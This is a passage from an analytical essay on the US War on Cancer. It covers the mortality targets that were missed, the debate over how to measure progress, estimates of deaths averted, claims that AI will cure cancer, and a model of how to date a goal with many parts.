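Lung cancer explains part of the shortfall. Its death rate among white women rose by 74 per cent over those 20 years. The planners had assumed that changes in smoking would affect deaths within ten years, but men's lung cancer deaths kept rising until 1990, decades after their smoking had peaked. The death rate from all other cancers fell by only about 11 per cent among white women and 8 per cent among white men, so the other parts of the plan must have fallen far short too.

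DeVita's one correct prediction was that better treatment would start to show in the death statistics early in the 1990s. The death rate did begin to fall then, although a drop in smoking accounts for much of the decline.

The goal also depended on funding. The NCI asked for $1.445 billion for fiscal 1986, rising to more than $2 billion in 1990, and the newsletter suggested that if the goal failed, it might be possible to identify which part Congress had underfunded. Tying a target to a budget gives the people who set it an excuse in advance for missing it. Friedman (2009), in *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control*, writes that it was apparent by the mid-1990s that the country would miss the goal. The NCI had stopped mentioning it well before 2000.

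### The American Cancer Society's challenge

In 1996 the American Cancer Society challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990, when it seemed to have peaked, and 2015. The American Cancer Society (2016) later reported a fall of 26 per cent, with falls of 32 per cent among men and 22 per cent among women. The 2015 figures were not yet available, so the researchers estimated them from the 2010 to 2014 trend.

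The 26 per cent seems about right. Weir and colleagues had made their own projections from data through 2009, which imply falls between 1990 and 2015 of 29 per cent among white men, 39 per cent among black men, 22 per cent among white women and 25 per cent among black women.

The average hides large differences between cancers:

| Change in death rate, 1990 to 2015 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | Down 53% | |
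| Breast | | Down 39% |
| Colorectal | Down 47% | Down 44% |
| Lung | Down 45% | Down 8% |
| All other cancers | Down 13% | Down 17% |

If the Society had promised only to halve deaths from prostate cancer, it would have succeeded. It called the overall result "a glass half full" and argued that a good goal is more ambitious than what would happen anyway but still achievable.

In 1998 the Society set a second goal, to cut incidence by 25 per cent between 1992 and 2015. In *A midpoint assessment of the American Cancer Society challenge goal* (2007), Sedjo, Byers and colleagues examined the trend up to 2004. Incidence is an awkward target because a screening programme that saves lives can raise it for years.

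The American Cancer Society (2019) had a clearer basis for its next target, a 40 per cent cut in the cancer death rate between 2015 and 2035. Its researchers found that from 2001 to 2015 the rate fell by 1.5 per cent a year overall and by 2.6 per cent a year among college graduates. They calculated that if everyone matched the graduates' pace from 2020, the rate would fall by 38.3 per cent over the period, which they rounded up. Bringing smoking, diet, screening and other habits to the graduates' levels would achieve only about half of the 40 per cent cut.

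The same figures give a rough date for meeting the 1996 goal. The death rate had fallen 26 per cent by 2015, and had to fall 32 per cent from that lower level to reach half its 1990 level. At 1.5 per cent a year, that would take until about 2041. If the whole country had matched the graduates from 2020 onward, the rate would reach that level in about 2032.

### The government's smaller targets

The Department of Health and Human Services set more modest targets in its ten-year health plans. In 2000 it aimed to cut the overall cancer death rate by 21 per cent, from 200.8 per 100,000 in 1999 to 158.6 in 2010. By 2009 the rate had fallen by 15 per cent among white men and black women and by 12 per cent among white women, according to figures in Weir and colleagues. The rate among black men, by far the highest at the start, had already fallen by 21 per cent.

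The next plan asked for cuts of 10 per cent between 2007 and 2020 for most of the cancers it covered, and 15 per cent for colorectal cancer. Weir and colleagues projected that existing trends would meet all of these targets except the one for melanoma. A target that existing trends will meet is useful for tracking progress, but meeting it is weak evidence that anyone's efforts made a difference.

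### An end to "suffering and death" by 2015

On 11 February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, who had been director of the NCI for a year, told its advisory board that the institute's new "challenge goal" was to "eliminate the suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015. His two predecessors had deliberately set no deadlines. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), the board members did not discuss the goal in the questions that followed.

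Von Eschenbach did not promise a cure. In the interview *2015*, published by the NCI (Miller 2003), he explained that doctors would eliminate many cancers and control the rest, so that people lived with them as they do with diabetes. But he gave no measure of suffering and no base year. If nobody was to die of cancer, the target death rate was presumably zero, far more ambitious than the halving that the NCI had just failed to achieve.

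He argued that knowledge and technology were advancing exponentially, almost like Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He thought it reasonable to extrapolate this growth and expect enough treatments to stop people dying of cancer. He compared cancer research to a penny that doubles every day and is worth more than $5 million after a month. As evidence he cited the number of published papers on cancer, which had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million.

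Those numbers don't support the comparison. They imply that the total doubled about every nine years, which would mean roughly two and a half times as many papers in 2015 as in 2003. More importantly, publishing more papers doesn't necessarily produce more treatments. Von Eschenbach himself mentioned that 100 new cancer drugs were in phase 3 trials at the end of 2002 and regulators approved only a handful of drugs a year.

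Robert Cook-Deegan, a science historian at Duke University, told The Cancer Letter that the pledge invited "regret in 2016". But von Eschenbach defended the goal before his board that June, and in October he ended his introduction to the NCI's budget request with "We will not fail!" Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate in medicine, later used the pledge as an example of scientists exaggerating what they can deliver, which he thought would lose them the public's trust.

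Cook-Deegan was right about the year. In 2016 von Eschenbach called the statement the biggest mistake of his life, according to MedPage Today's *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), though he still thought the idea was right and blamed the way he had presented it. Cancer kills more than 600,000 Americans a year, up from about 550,000 in 2001, although the population has grown and aged since then.

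### The Cancer Moonshot

President Barack Obama launched the Cancer Moonshot in 2016 and put his vice-president, Joe Biden, in charge. The White House wanted to fit a decade's worth of advances into five years, but it was impossible to say whether this succeeded because nobody had defined a year's worth of advances. A commentary in Fortune (2016) called the proposed $755 million "a measly sum", since developing a single drug can cost a company up to $5 billion and take ten years. *Shooting for the Moon* (Banik, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) puts the money that followed at $1.8 billion, spread over more than 240 research projects and 70 programmes.

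As president, Biden relaunched the programme in February 2022 with a checkable goal. Kisiel, Ebbert and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the Cancer Screening Paradigm*, give it as cutting cancer mortality by at least 50 per cent over the next 25 years, which sets the deadline at 2047. The goal dates from the relaunch, not from 2016 as Banik and colleagues state.

The target of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years, by 2047, matches the American Cancer Society's 1996 challenge, when the rate fell about half as much as the challenge called for. Halving the rate in 25 years requires a fall of 2.7 per cent a year, slightly faster than the fall among college graduates between 2001 and 2015. At the whole population's pace of 1.5 per cent a year, the rate would fall by about 31 per cent by 2047 and would not halve until the late 2060s.

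Canada's target was to prevent half of the cancer deaths projected for 2050, which it could do without halving today's death rate. Banik and colleagues estimated how much of this Canada could achieve with existing knowledge. They simulated a country that, by 2030, had cut smoking, poor diet, inactivity and other known risks to their lowest plausible levels, and in which everyone eligible for screening took part. This prevented about a third of the projected deaths, so the remaining 16 or 17 percentage points would have to come from new discoveries or better treatment. Halving these risks instead, which the researchers considered more realistic though still ambitious, would prevent about 15 per cent of deaths.

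The regular NCI budget, which pays for most fundamental cancer research in the United States, rose from about $4 billion in 2003 to $7.2 billion in 2025, at best keeping pace with consumer prices.

| Set by | Target | Base year | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI, 1984 | Halve the death rate | 1980 | 2000 | Down 8% for white men, up 1% for white women |
| American Cancer Society, 1996 | Halve the death rate | 1990 | 2015 | Down 26% |
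| Federal health department, 2000 | Cut the death rate by 21% | 1999 | 2010 | Down 15% for white men and 12% for white women by 2009 |
| Von Eschenbach, 2003 | End suffering and death from cancer | None | 2015 | Missed |
| Federal health department, 2010 | Cut death rates from selected cancers by 10 to 15% | 2007 | 2020 | In 2015, on course for all but melanoma |
| White House, 2016 | A decade's advances in five years | None | 2021 | No way to measure it |
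| American Cancer Society, 2019 | Cut the death rate by 40% | 2015 | 2035 | Open |
| White House, 2022 | Cut the death rate by at least half | 2022 | 2047 | Open |

### From a cure to a percentage

A percentage goal makes forecasting much easier. In 2016 the American Cancer Society could report that it had reached about half its target and identify the cancers responsible. Nobody could have reported progress toward a "cure" that way in 1976. A percentage goal also requires planners to show how the parts add up, so readers can see that the NCI's did not.

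But a percentage target is further from the cure the public hoped for in 1971, since less smoking and more screening could halve the death rate without helping anyone with advanced disease. Percentage targets also have no natural end. If the United States reaches the 2047 target, roughly half of today's death rate will remain, and someone will probably set a new target from a new base year. This happened after 2015, when the American Cancer Society replaced its unmet 50 per cent target with a 40 per cent target from a lower starting point.

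### AI and the cure for cancer

In the past few years the leaders of AI companies have started promising a cure again. In September 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Like the cancer specialists who had assured Yarborough that a billion dollars a year would bring a cure "within a decade", Altman named the resources needed, but he gave no date. The AI news site Transformer points out that the world's AI data centres already use an estimated 30 gigawatts, but this doesn't refute Altman, because many companies share those machines and use them mostly for other things.

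Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast more specifically in 2024 that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after sufficiently powerful AI arrived. In 2026 he conceded that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive. He accepted the criticism that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and said that what would work was "actually curing cancer".

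Emilia Javorsky is a doctor at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that the companies are wrong to think a shortage of intelligence is holding cancer research back. By some estimates medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has barely grown. Von Eschenbach had predicted success on the basis of the same kind of growth.

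She sees three main limits:

- **Biology.** Mathematics and physics have known rules that an AI can reason from, and biology does not. Cancer also changes as it grows and differs between patients.
- **Data.** AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a public database that scientists had filled over decades. Nothing comparable exists for cancer.
- **Trials.** Researchers could test a COVID vaccine quickly because people fall ill within days of infection. In cancer they often have to follow patients for five or six years, and there are only so many patients.

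Javorsky is enthusiastic about narrower AI tools, such as those that read mammograms or predict whether a drug will be toxic. She objects to how money is being spent, comparing the NCI's $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she expects companies to put into building superintelligence in 2026.

Her strongest point is about trials. Her claim that more knowledge has achieved little is weaker, because a count of papers is a poor measure of understanding, and because childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer became curable. She also told the Center for Humane Technology that covering the Earth in computer chips would not be enough to simulate a minute of one person's biology. That may be true, but nobody needed such a simulation to develop imatinib or daraxonrasib.

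The developers' best reply is that intelligence can make trials shorter and less wasteful, even though it can't make patients' bodies work faster. Amodei expects AI to produce many drugs that "work really well out of the blue", and he wants regulators to be ready to approve them sooner. The statistics give him some support. For a trial that compares survival in two equal groups, the number of deaths needed is roughly:

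deaths needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. That number of deaths gives the trial a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance. A trial of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.70, the figure the researchers used to plan the daraxonrasib trial, needs about 330 deaths. At 0.40, the ratio they found, about 50 would have been enough.

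AI could also help researchers choose which drugs to test, since only about one in five that enter human trials is approved. If AI could pick only drugs that would be approved, the same number of trials would yield about five times as many. Even that upper limit is only half of the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicted. The rest would have to come from smaller trials, faster laboratory work or drugs that help each patient much more.

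Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that a better drug does not make it quicker to prove that the drug works. This is only partly true of metastatic pancreatic cancer, where half the patients on chemotherapy died within seven months, so a large benefit shows up quickly. Her objection mostly holds for cancers caught early, because most of those patients live for years and a difference in deaths takes a long time to appear. Doctors could use an earlier sign, such as a blood marker, but long trials would first have to show that it predicts survival. Amodei's five to ten years might therefore be enough for the cancers that kill fastest, if AI finds the drugs, but it leaves little time to prove a cure for the slower ones.

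## Has the War on Cancer succeeded?

The campaign missed its boldest deadlines, but it could still have done a lot of good. After adjusting for age, Americans are about a third less likely to die of cancer in a given year than they were in 1991. However, cancer kills more Americans each year than it did then, and more than 20 years after the Act the death rate was still higher than when Nixon signed it. Doctors and statisticians have argued since the 1980s about which of these measures matters most.

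### The death rate since 1970

The age-standardised cancer death rate rose for about two decades after 1970 and then fell. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) tracks the rate up to 2006, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* gives the latest figures. Both standardise to the US population of 2000, so their figures are comparable.

| Deaths per 100,000 | Men | Women |
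|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 249.3 | 163.0 |
| Peak (1990 for men, 1991 for women) | 279.8 | 175.3 |
| 2006 | 221.1 | 153.7 |
| Average for 2019 to 2023 | 171.5 | 126.3 |
| Latest figure against 1970 | Down 31% | Down 23% |
| Latest figure against the peak | Down 39% | Down 28% |

The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that the US cancer death rate for both sexes combined fell 34 per cent from its 1991 peak to 2023. Havas and colleagues found a fall of 27 per cent because they measured from 1971 to 2019.

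Measuring from either 1971 or 1991 gives a skewed picture of the campaign. The Act passed in 1971, so that is the natural year to start from, but much of the rise in the cancer death rate over the next 20 years came from cigarettes people had smoked before then. Starting in 1991 leaves out that rise and counts the benefits of the decline in smoking as a success of the campaign.

The number of Americans killed by cancer each year rose from 278,562 in 1962 to 433,795 in 1982 and 613,352 in 2023, and is projected to reach 626,140 in 2026. Between 2022 and 2023, deaths rose by about 5,000 while the age-standardised rate fell from 143.6 to 141.4 per 100,000. Deaths rose despite the lower rate because the population grew and aged. The number of deaths is useful for planning hospital wards, but the rate is the better measure of progress.

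### Bailar's challenge

In May 1986, two years after the NCI set out to halve the cancer death rate by 2000, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a critique of the effort against cancer. *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) reported that between 1962 and 1982 the number of cancer deaths rose by 56 per cent and the age-adjusted death rate by 9 per cent. But five-year relative survival improved, from 46.8 per cent for white patients diagnosed in 1973 to 49.2 per cent for those diagnosed in 1978. Bailar and Smith wrote that choosing among such measures could convey "any impression from overwhelming success against cancer to disaster".

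John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith, of the University of Iowa, chose the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers together to measure progress against cancer. Using it stops people from picking out the cancers that suit their argument, and it measures the outcome patients care about most. Bailar and Smith distrusted survival rates because of overdiagnosis. In trials of lung cancer screening at the time, screening found more cancers, at earlier stages and with better survival, but almost as many screened patients died as unscreened ones.

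Some colleagues wanted to leave lung cancer out, since smoking had caused the rise. Without it, the death rate had fallen 13 per cent since 1950 instead of rising 8 per cent. Bailar and Smith replied that lung cancer was the clearest example of treatment failing. They added that deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had dropped for reasons largely unrelated to treatment. With all three left out, the rate had fallen only from 130.1 per 100,000 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. They concluded that 35 years of work focused mainly on treatment "must be judged a qualified failure" and that prevention should get more of the research money, even if treatment got less.

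DeVita, the NCI's director, called the article irresponsible. In a letter to the journal, he and David Korn of Stanford argued that people who died in 1982 had mostly been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975 or earlier, when the Act's money had only just started to arrive. Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis, so any major improvement by 1981 should have shown up in the deaths for 1983. But their answer leaves out the years it can take doctors to adopt a new treatment. Ezra Greenspan, a New York oncologist, wrote that chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery had begun in the mid-1970s but did not become common until the 1980s.

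Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, objected to combining age groups whose death rates were moving in opposite directions. Between 1950 and 1980 the cancer death rate fell by 31 per cent among people aged 30 to 34 and rose by 21 per cent among those aged 65 to 69. Bailar and Smith replied that the fall meant 8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people and the rise meant 125 more. They were right about the number of deaths, but falling rates among the young can also be an early sign that rates will fall among older people, as they were with lung cancer.

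### The second round

*Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) extended the analysis to 1994, when the death rate was 6.0 per cent higher than in 1970 but 1.0 per cent lower than in 1991. The health department and the American Cancer Society had recently announced a larger fall. The figures differed partly because of the choice of standard population.

The choice of standard population can change how much the overall death rate appears to rise. Suppose the death rate among people under 55 falls from 40 to 30 per 100,000, while the rate among older people rises from 800 to 920. If 10 per cent of the standard population is 55 or older, the combined rate rises by 3 per cent, from 116 to 119. If 25 per cent is, it rises by 10 per cent, from 230 to 252.5. Since 1970, actual rates had also fallen among younger people and risen among older people, much as in this example. The health department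 and the Society had used the younger populations of 1940 and 1970, whereas Bailar and Heather Gornik used that of 1990, which was closer to the years they were studying.

They expected the death rate to keep falling, mainly because people had been giving up smoking, but they called the effect of new treatments on deaths "largely disappointing". Better treatment had roughly halved death rates from childhood cancers since the 1970s, yet children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993. They were also sceptical of the new drugs that molecular biology seemed to promise, because researchers had expressed similar hopes about chemotherapy, tumour viruses and immunology.

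Bailar told one interviewer that two-thirds of the NCI's budget should go to prevention. When The Cancer Letter asked where the figure came from, he called it a "rubber number". Three weeks after the article appeared, the NCI's new director, Richard Klausner, responded to the article before a Senate subcommittee. *Progress Against Cancer* (Klausner, 1997) put prevention at 38 per cent of the budget and treatment at 35 per cent, though it counted research into the causes of cancer as prevention.

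Klausner thought it was a mistake to lump all cancers together. A decline in smoking explained the fall in lung cancer, early detection explained most of the fall in colorectal cancer, and nobody knew why stomach cancer had declined so much. He expected treatment to matter more in future and reminded the senators that curing childhood leukaemia had taken decades. He also mentioned gains that death rates don't measure, such as less disfiguring surgery and better pain control. He suspected that prevention was being hyped as much as Bailar thought cures were.

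The journalist Clifton Leaf asked in Fortune (2004) why the country was not winning the war on cancer, though most of the dozens of researchers and doctors he had interviewed were optimistic. Jemal and colleagues at the American Cancer Society replied to such critics in 2010. By 2006 the death rate was below its 1970 level for both men and women, and it had fallen since the early 1990s for 15 of the 19 most common cancers. Lung cancer accounted for 37 per cent of the decline among men, and breast cancer for 37 per cent among women. Death rates had risen for liver cancer in both sexes, for melanoma and oesophageal cancer in men, and for pancreatic cancer in women.

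The Society raises money for cancer research, so it has an interest in reporting progress, but its figures came from the same government death records that Bailar used. The progress they show was modest. In 2006, the death rate among women was only 6 per cent lower than in 1970. The improvement was larger at younger ages. Americans lost 4.4 million years of life before the age of 75 to cancer in 2006, and would have lost 6.4 million at 1970 death rates.

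### What "4.8 million deaths averted" means

The American Cancer Society estimates that falling death rates prevented 4.8 million cancer deaths between 1991 and 2023, about 3.26 million among men and 1.56 million among women (ScienceAlert, 2026).

Nobody can identify the people whose deaths were averted, because the estimate comes from comparing expected deaths with actual deaths. The researchers multiply each age group's cancer death rate in the peak year, 1990 for men and 1991 for women, by the number of people in that age group in each later year. This gives the deaths that would have occurred if rates had stayed at their peak. They then subtract the actual deaths and add up the differences.

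Cancer killed 613,352 people in 2023, when the death rate was 34 per cent below its peak. At the peak rate, about 929,000 people would have died (613,352 ÷ 0.66), so the decline averted roughly 316,000 deaths that year.

The method assumes that death rates would otherwise have stayed at their peak for more than 30 years. They had been rising for decades and might have gone higher, in which case 4.8 million is too low. But part of the total comes from decisions about smoking that people made long before 1991, and those would have lowered lung cancer deaths anyway.

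The total of 4.8 million averted deaths also depends on using the peak death rates as the baseline. With 1970 rates, the same rough calculation gives about 230,000 deaths averted in 2023 instead of 316,000, and the years around 1990 would show extra deaths. Some averted deaths may only be postponed, as Jemal and colleagues acknowledged, since someone who escapes one cancer may die of another later. They put the total at about 767,000 by 2006, so most of the 4.8 million came after that.

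### Prevention, screening and treatment

The subtraction can't show why the rates fell. For that, researchers need a model of what each change did. In *Estimation of cancer deaths averted from prevention, screening and treatment efforts*, Katrina Goddard of the NCI and her colleagues modelled five cancers from 1975 to 2020. For breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, they compared four versions of history:

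- no advances at all
- better prevention or screening only
- better treatment only
- both

In the "no advances" version, care stayed as it was in 1975, or in 1990 for prostate cancer. The researchers credited treatment with the difference in deaths between "no advances" and "better treatment only", and prevention and screening with the further difference between "better treatment only" and "both". They used simpler methods for lung and cervical cancer.

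| | Deaths averted | Prevention and screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate (from 1990) | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | Negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 80% | 20% |

The split between treatment and screening depends on which is counted first, because their benefits overlap. Finding a tumour early helps less if doctors can already treat it well when they find it late. Suppose 100 people would die with no advances, 70 with better treatment alone, 80 with screening alone and 60 with both. Goddard's method counts treatment first, which credits it with 30 lives and screening with 10. Counting screening first would credit each with 20. Her method assigns the overlap to treatment, so the 80 per cent for prevention and screening is not a result of favouring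 them.

But the 80 per cent figure mostly reflects lung cancer deaths averted because people smoked less, so it doesn't describe cancer in general. Without lung cancer, the model gives about 2.5 million deaths averted, about 55 per cent of them by screening and 45 per cent by treatment.

The five cancers account for only 42 per cent of US cancer deaths. The researchers left out pancreatic, liver and ovarian cancer because the models for them are less developed. They also left out rare cancers, which include most of those that chemotherapy cured. The prostate figure is uncertain too. Jemal and colleagues note that a European trial found that screening with the PSA blood test saved lives but an American trial found no such benefit, and that prostate cancer deaths also fell in countries where few men had the test. The study ends in 2020, too early to capture much of the benefit from recent drugs.

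Goddard's count of 5.94 million averted deaths from five cancers is higher than the American Cancer Society's count of 4.8 million for all cancers because the two use different periods and baselines. Goddard's count starts 16 years earlier and compares actual lung cancer deaths with the number expected if people had kept smoking as they did before 1964. The American Cancer Society's count assumes only that death rates would have stayed at their peak.

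### Who turned out to be right

Bailar was right that the NCI would not halve the cancer death rate by 2000. In 1997, he also correctly predicted that the rate would keep falling, mostly through prevention and early detection.

But he underestimated treatment. Klausner told the senators that drugs given alongside breast cancer surgery probably explained most of the recent fall in breast cancer deaths, and in Goddard's model treatment accounts for three-quarters of the breast cancer deaths averted. This also supports DeVita's argument about delay, since the benefits of trials from the 1970s were hard to see in the 1982 national statistics. Later drugs brought further gains. *Cancer statistics, 2026* reports that five-year survival for all metastatic cancers rose from 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 35 per cent for people diagnosed in 2015 to 2021, and that survival for myeloma, a blood cancer,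 rose from 32 to 62 per cent. Survival figures can exaggerate progress, but gains this large are probably real.

Nobody has settled whether the NCI should have moved money from treatment research to prevention research. The best evidence for prevention is the fall in smoking, which needed no new discoveries about cancer. Bailar and Gornik thought the government had played little part in the public's change of habits. Their evidence makes a strong case for cigarette taxes but a weaker one for shifting the research budget. They also admitted that prevention research might disappoint as much as treatment research had.

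### What would have happened without the Act

Some of what reduced cancer deaths would have happened without the Act, so one test of its effect is to compare the United States with countries that did not pass such a law. La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli (2021) estimate in *Progress in cancer epidemiology* that the 27 countries of the European Union avoided 4.96 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021, close to the American figure for almost the same period.

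The European Union has about a third more people, so the American gain is somewhat larger per head. About a third of the European total came from stomach cancer, which had become much less common in the United States decades earlier. Jemal and colleagues attribute the decline in stomach cancer to refrigeration, which reduced people's reliance on salted and smoked food, and to fewer infections with a stomach bacterium. However, the larger American gain is not necessarily due to the Act. Americans may have given up smoking sooner, and European women had seen no reduction in lung cancer deaths.

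Canada's history is similar. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* reports that death rates for most cancers peaked many years ago, although the number of deaths has grown, and that prevention and cheap screening tests helped most. The earlier rise in death rates was not limited to the United States either. In a letter about Bailar and Smith's article, World Health Organization staff reported that cancer death rates among men rose by 19 per cent across 28 developed countries between 1960 and 1980. The early failure to bring down American death rates and their later decline are therefore both weak evidence about whether the Act worked.

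Other countries are also a poor control group, because medical knowledge spreads between countries. European patients received treatments that American researchers developed with NCI money, and American children with leukaemia benefited from Riehm's work in West Berlin. If the Act sped up research everywhere, comparing the United States with Europe would hide its effect.

Goddard's figures give a crude upper limit on the Act's share of the deaths averted from the five cancers she studied. If the Act deserved credit for every death that better treatment and screening averted, and none for the fall in smoking, it would account for about 2.6 million of the 5.94 million deaths averted. This is surely too high, since doctors were already using Pap smears in the 1950s, and drug companies and foreign researchers developed many of the treatments. But it leaves out childhood leukaemia, testicular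 cancer and any help the NCI gave to the campaign against smoking. For these five cancers, the Act's share is probably well under half.

Without the National Cancer Act, the US would still have had a National Cancer Institute, so the fair comparison is between the research that took place and what a smaller, slower-growing institute would have produced. Nobody knows which discoveries would have been made anyway, or how much later. Some results of decades of research, such as the drug daraxonrasib, have only just started to arrive.

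## How to date a goal with many parts

Doctors can cure most children with leukaemia but very few people with pancreatic cancer. Anyone who wants a single date for the conquest of cancer therefore has to decide how many cancers must be brought under control, and how much progress is needed against each. That decision is a completion rule, and the date the rule is met is the goal's achievement date. The rule might require a cure for every cancer, a cure for half of them, or an average survival rate above some level. None of these is obviously wrong, and the dates they give for the War on Cancer run from the 1970s to the next century.

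### Counting cancers

*Cancer statistics, 2026* gives American five-year relative survival for 23 cancer sites, counting the colon and rectum as one.

| | 1975 to 1977 | 1995 to 1997 | 2015 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with survival of 90% or more | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Sites with survival of 50% or more | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| Average of the 23 sites | 49% | 57% | 64% |
| Survival for all patients together | 49% | 63% | 70% |

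If the goal is for at least half of these 23 cancers to have a survival rate of 50 per cent, the campaign had succeeded by 1975 to 1977, when 13 of them did. That was before most of the research it paid for could reach patients. If the required rate is 90 per cent, the goal has still not been met. Only thyroid cancer had reached that rate in the 1970s. Prostate cancer, testicular cancer and melanoma had joined it by the mid-1990s, and breast cancer has done so since, which makes five of the 12 needed. Hodgkin lymphoma is one point short.

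Small changes to a rule can also change the date when a goal counts as achieved. Colorectal and kidney cancer both stood at exactly 50 per cent in the 1970s. If the threshold were 51 per cent, only 11 sites would have met it, one short of half, and the date would move to some point in the following 20 years.

Survival fell for three cancers between the first period and the last, from 87 to 81 per cent for the body of the uterus, from 66 to 62 for the larynx and from 69 to 68 for the cervix. A rule that required survival to improve for every cancer would still not be met. The smaller changes may mean little, because the early figures come from nine areas of the country and the latest from registries that cover 42 per cent of the population. Screening also distorts the cervical figure.

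An average can count each cancer equally, as in the third row of the table, or each patient equally, as in the fourth. The fourth row is higher because prostate cancer accounts for nearly a third of new cases in men and breast cancer for nearly a third in women, and most of those patients survive. If the goal were an average survival rate of 60 per cent, a straight line between the figures would put the date at about 1992 by patient and about 2005 by cancer. Part of that gap comes from overdiagnosis through the PSA blood test, which helped raise prostate cancer survival from 68 to 97 per cent in 20 years.

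The forecaster also has to decide which patients must reach the standard. Six cancer sites now have survival of 90 per cent or more among white Americans, but only two, prostate and thyroid, do among Black Americans.

### How long the last part takes

A simple model shows why the rules disagree by so much. Suppose a goal has 23 parts and progress on one doesn't help with any other. Each unsolved part has the same chance of being solved in any year, however long people have worked on it, so the waits follow an exponential distribution. The average wait for a part is 50 years, a round number chosen for illustration.

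At the start, any of 23 parts could be solved next, so the average wait for the first success is 50 ÷ 23, or about 2 years. Then 22 parts remain, and the next success takes another 50 ÷ 22 years on average. The waits get longer as fewer parts are left, and the final part takes 50 years by itself. The average time to finish everything is:

50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/23) ≈ 187 years

The twelfth success, which takes the total past half, needs only the twelve shortest of these waits:

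50 × (1/23 + 1/22 + … + 1/12) ≈ 36 years

The same project, with the same difficulty and effort, therefore takes 2, 36 or 187 years depending on whether the rule requires one part, half the parts or all of them.

These dates depend on the parts being independent. If all 23 instead require the same breakthrough, which takes 50 years on average, the three dates are the same. The table also includes two cases in between. The average wait for a single part is 50 years in every row.

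| How the parts get solved | First part | Twelfth part | Last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a constant chance each year | 2 years | 36 years | 187 years |
| One shared breakthrough (25 years on average), then separate waits averaging 25 | 26 years | 43 years | 118 years |
| One breakthrough solves everything | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| Independently, each taking anywhere from 25 to 75 years | 27 years | 50 years | 73 years |

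Cancer probably falls between the first two rows. Combination chemotherapy worked on several cancers, and a few drugs work on any tumour with the right mutation, but most of the progress against leukaemia did not help against pancreatic cancer. The last row shows that the 187-year figure also depends on some parts being extremely slow. With a constant chance each year, about one part in 20 takes more than 150 years, and a goal with 23 parts will usually include at least one of those. If no part could take longer than 75 years, the whole goal would be finished by then.

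With 100 independent parts, about one for each type of cancer, instead of 23, the halfway point hardly moves, at 34 years, but finishing all of them takes 259. How finely a forecaster divides the goal therefore matters much more under the "all" rule than under the "half" rule.

The most quoted fact about the War on Cancer, that it remains unfinished after 55 years, is therefore much less informative than it sounds. In the first row's model, about 15 of the 23 cancers would be solved after 55 years, and the chance that all of them were solved would be about 1 in 11,000. Even if each cancer took only 20 years on average, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one was unsolved after 55 years.

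The survival table gives a rough estimate of the average wait for a cancer to reach a given survival rate. Of the 22 sites below 90 per cent in the mid-1970s, four had passed that mark about 42 years later. If the yearly chance of passing was constant, the average wait is about 210 years. Of the ten sites below 50 per cent, four had passed that mark, so the average wait on the same assumption is about 80 years. Each estimate rests on only four successes, and earlier diagnosis inflates some of the survival rates. Still, the choice of which survival rate counts as a cure changes the estimated wait by a factor of more than two.

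### An average with a deadline

An average seems to avoid the problem of deciding how many cancers must improve. England's 2015 cancer strategy used one, aiming for 75 per cent of people diagnosed with cancer in 2034 to survive it for at least ten years.

Coleman, Matz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends over 48 years in a one-number index of survival*, track progress towards this with the Cancer Survival Index for England and Wales. They sorted the records of 10.8 million adults diagnosed between 1971 and 2018 into 185 groups by type of cancer, sex and five age bands. For each group they estimated net survival, which is survival after allowing for deaths from other causes. The index is the average of these estimates, with each group weighted in every year by its share of the patients diagnosed between 1996 and 1999.

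With fixed weights, a change in the mix of cancers cannot raise the average by itself. Suppose equal numbers of people get two cancers, one with a survival rate of 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent, so the average is 50 per cent. If the milder cancer grows to 70 per cent of cases, a simple average rises to 62 per cent although no patient's chances have improved, while the index stays at 50.

| Year of diagnosis | Survive one year | Survive five years | Survive ten years |
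|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | 46.5% | 28.8% | 23.7% |
| 1980–81 | 51.8% | 32.9% | 27.0% |
| 1990–91 | 57.9% | 38.9% | 32.5% |
| 2000–01 | 64.6% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| 2005–06 | 67.7% | 50.9% | 45.2% |
| 2010–11 | 70.4% | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| 2018 | 74.0% | 56.6% | 49.8% |

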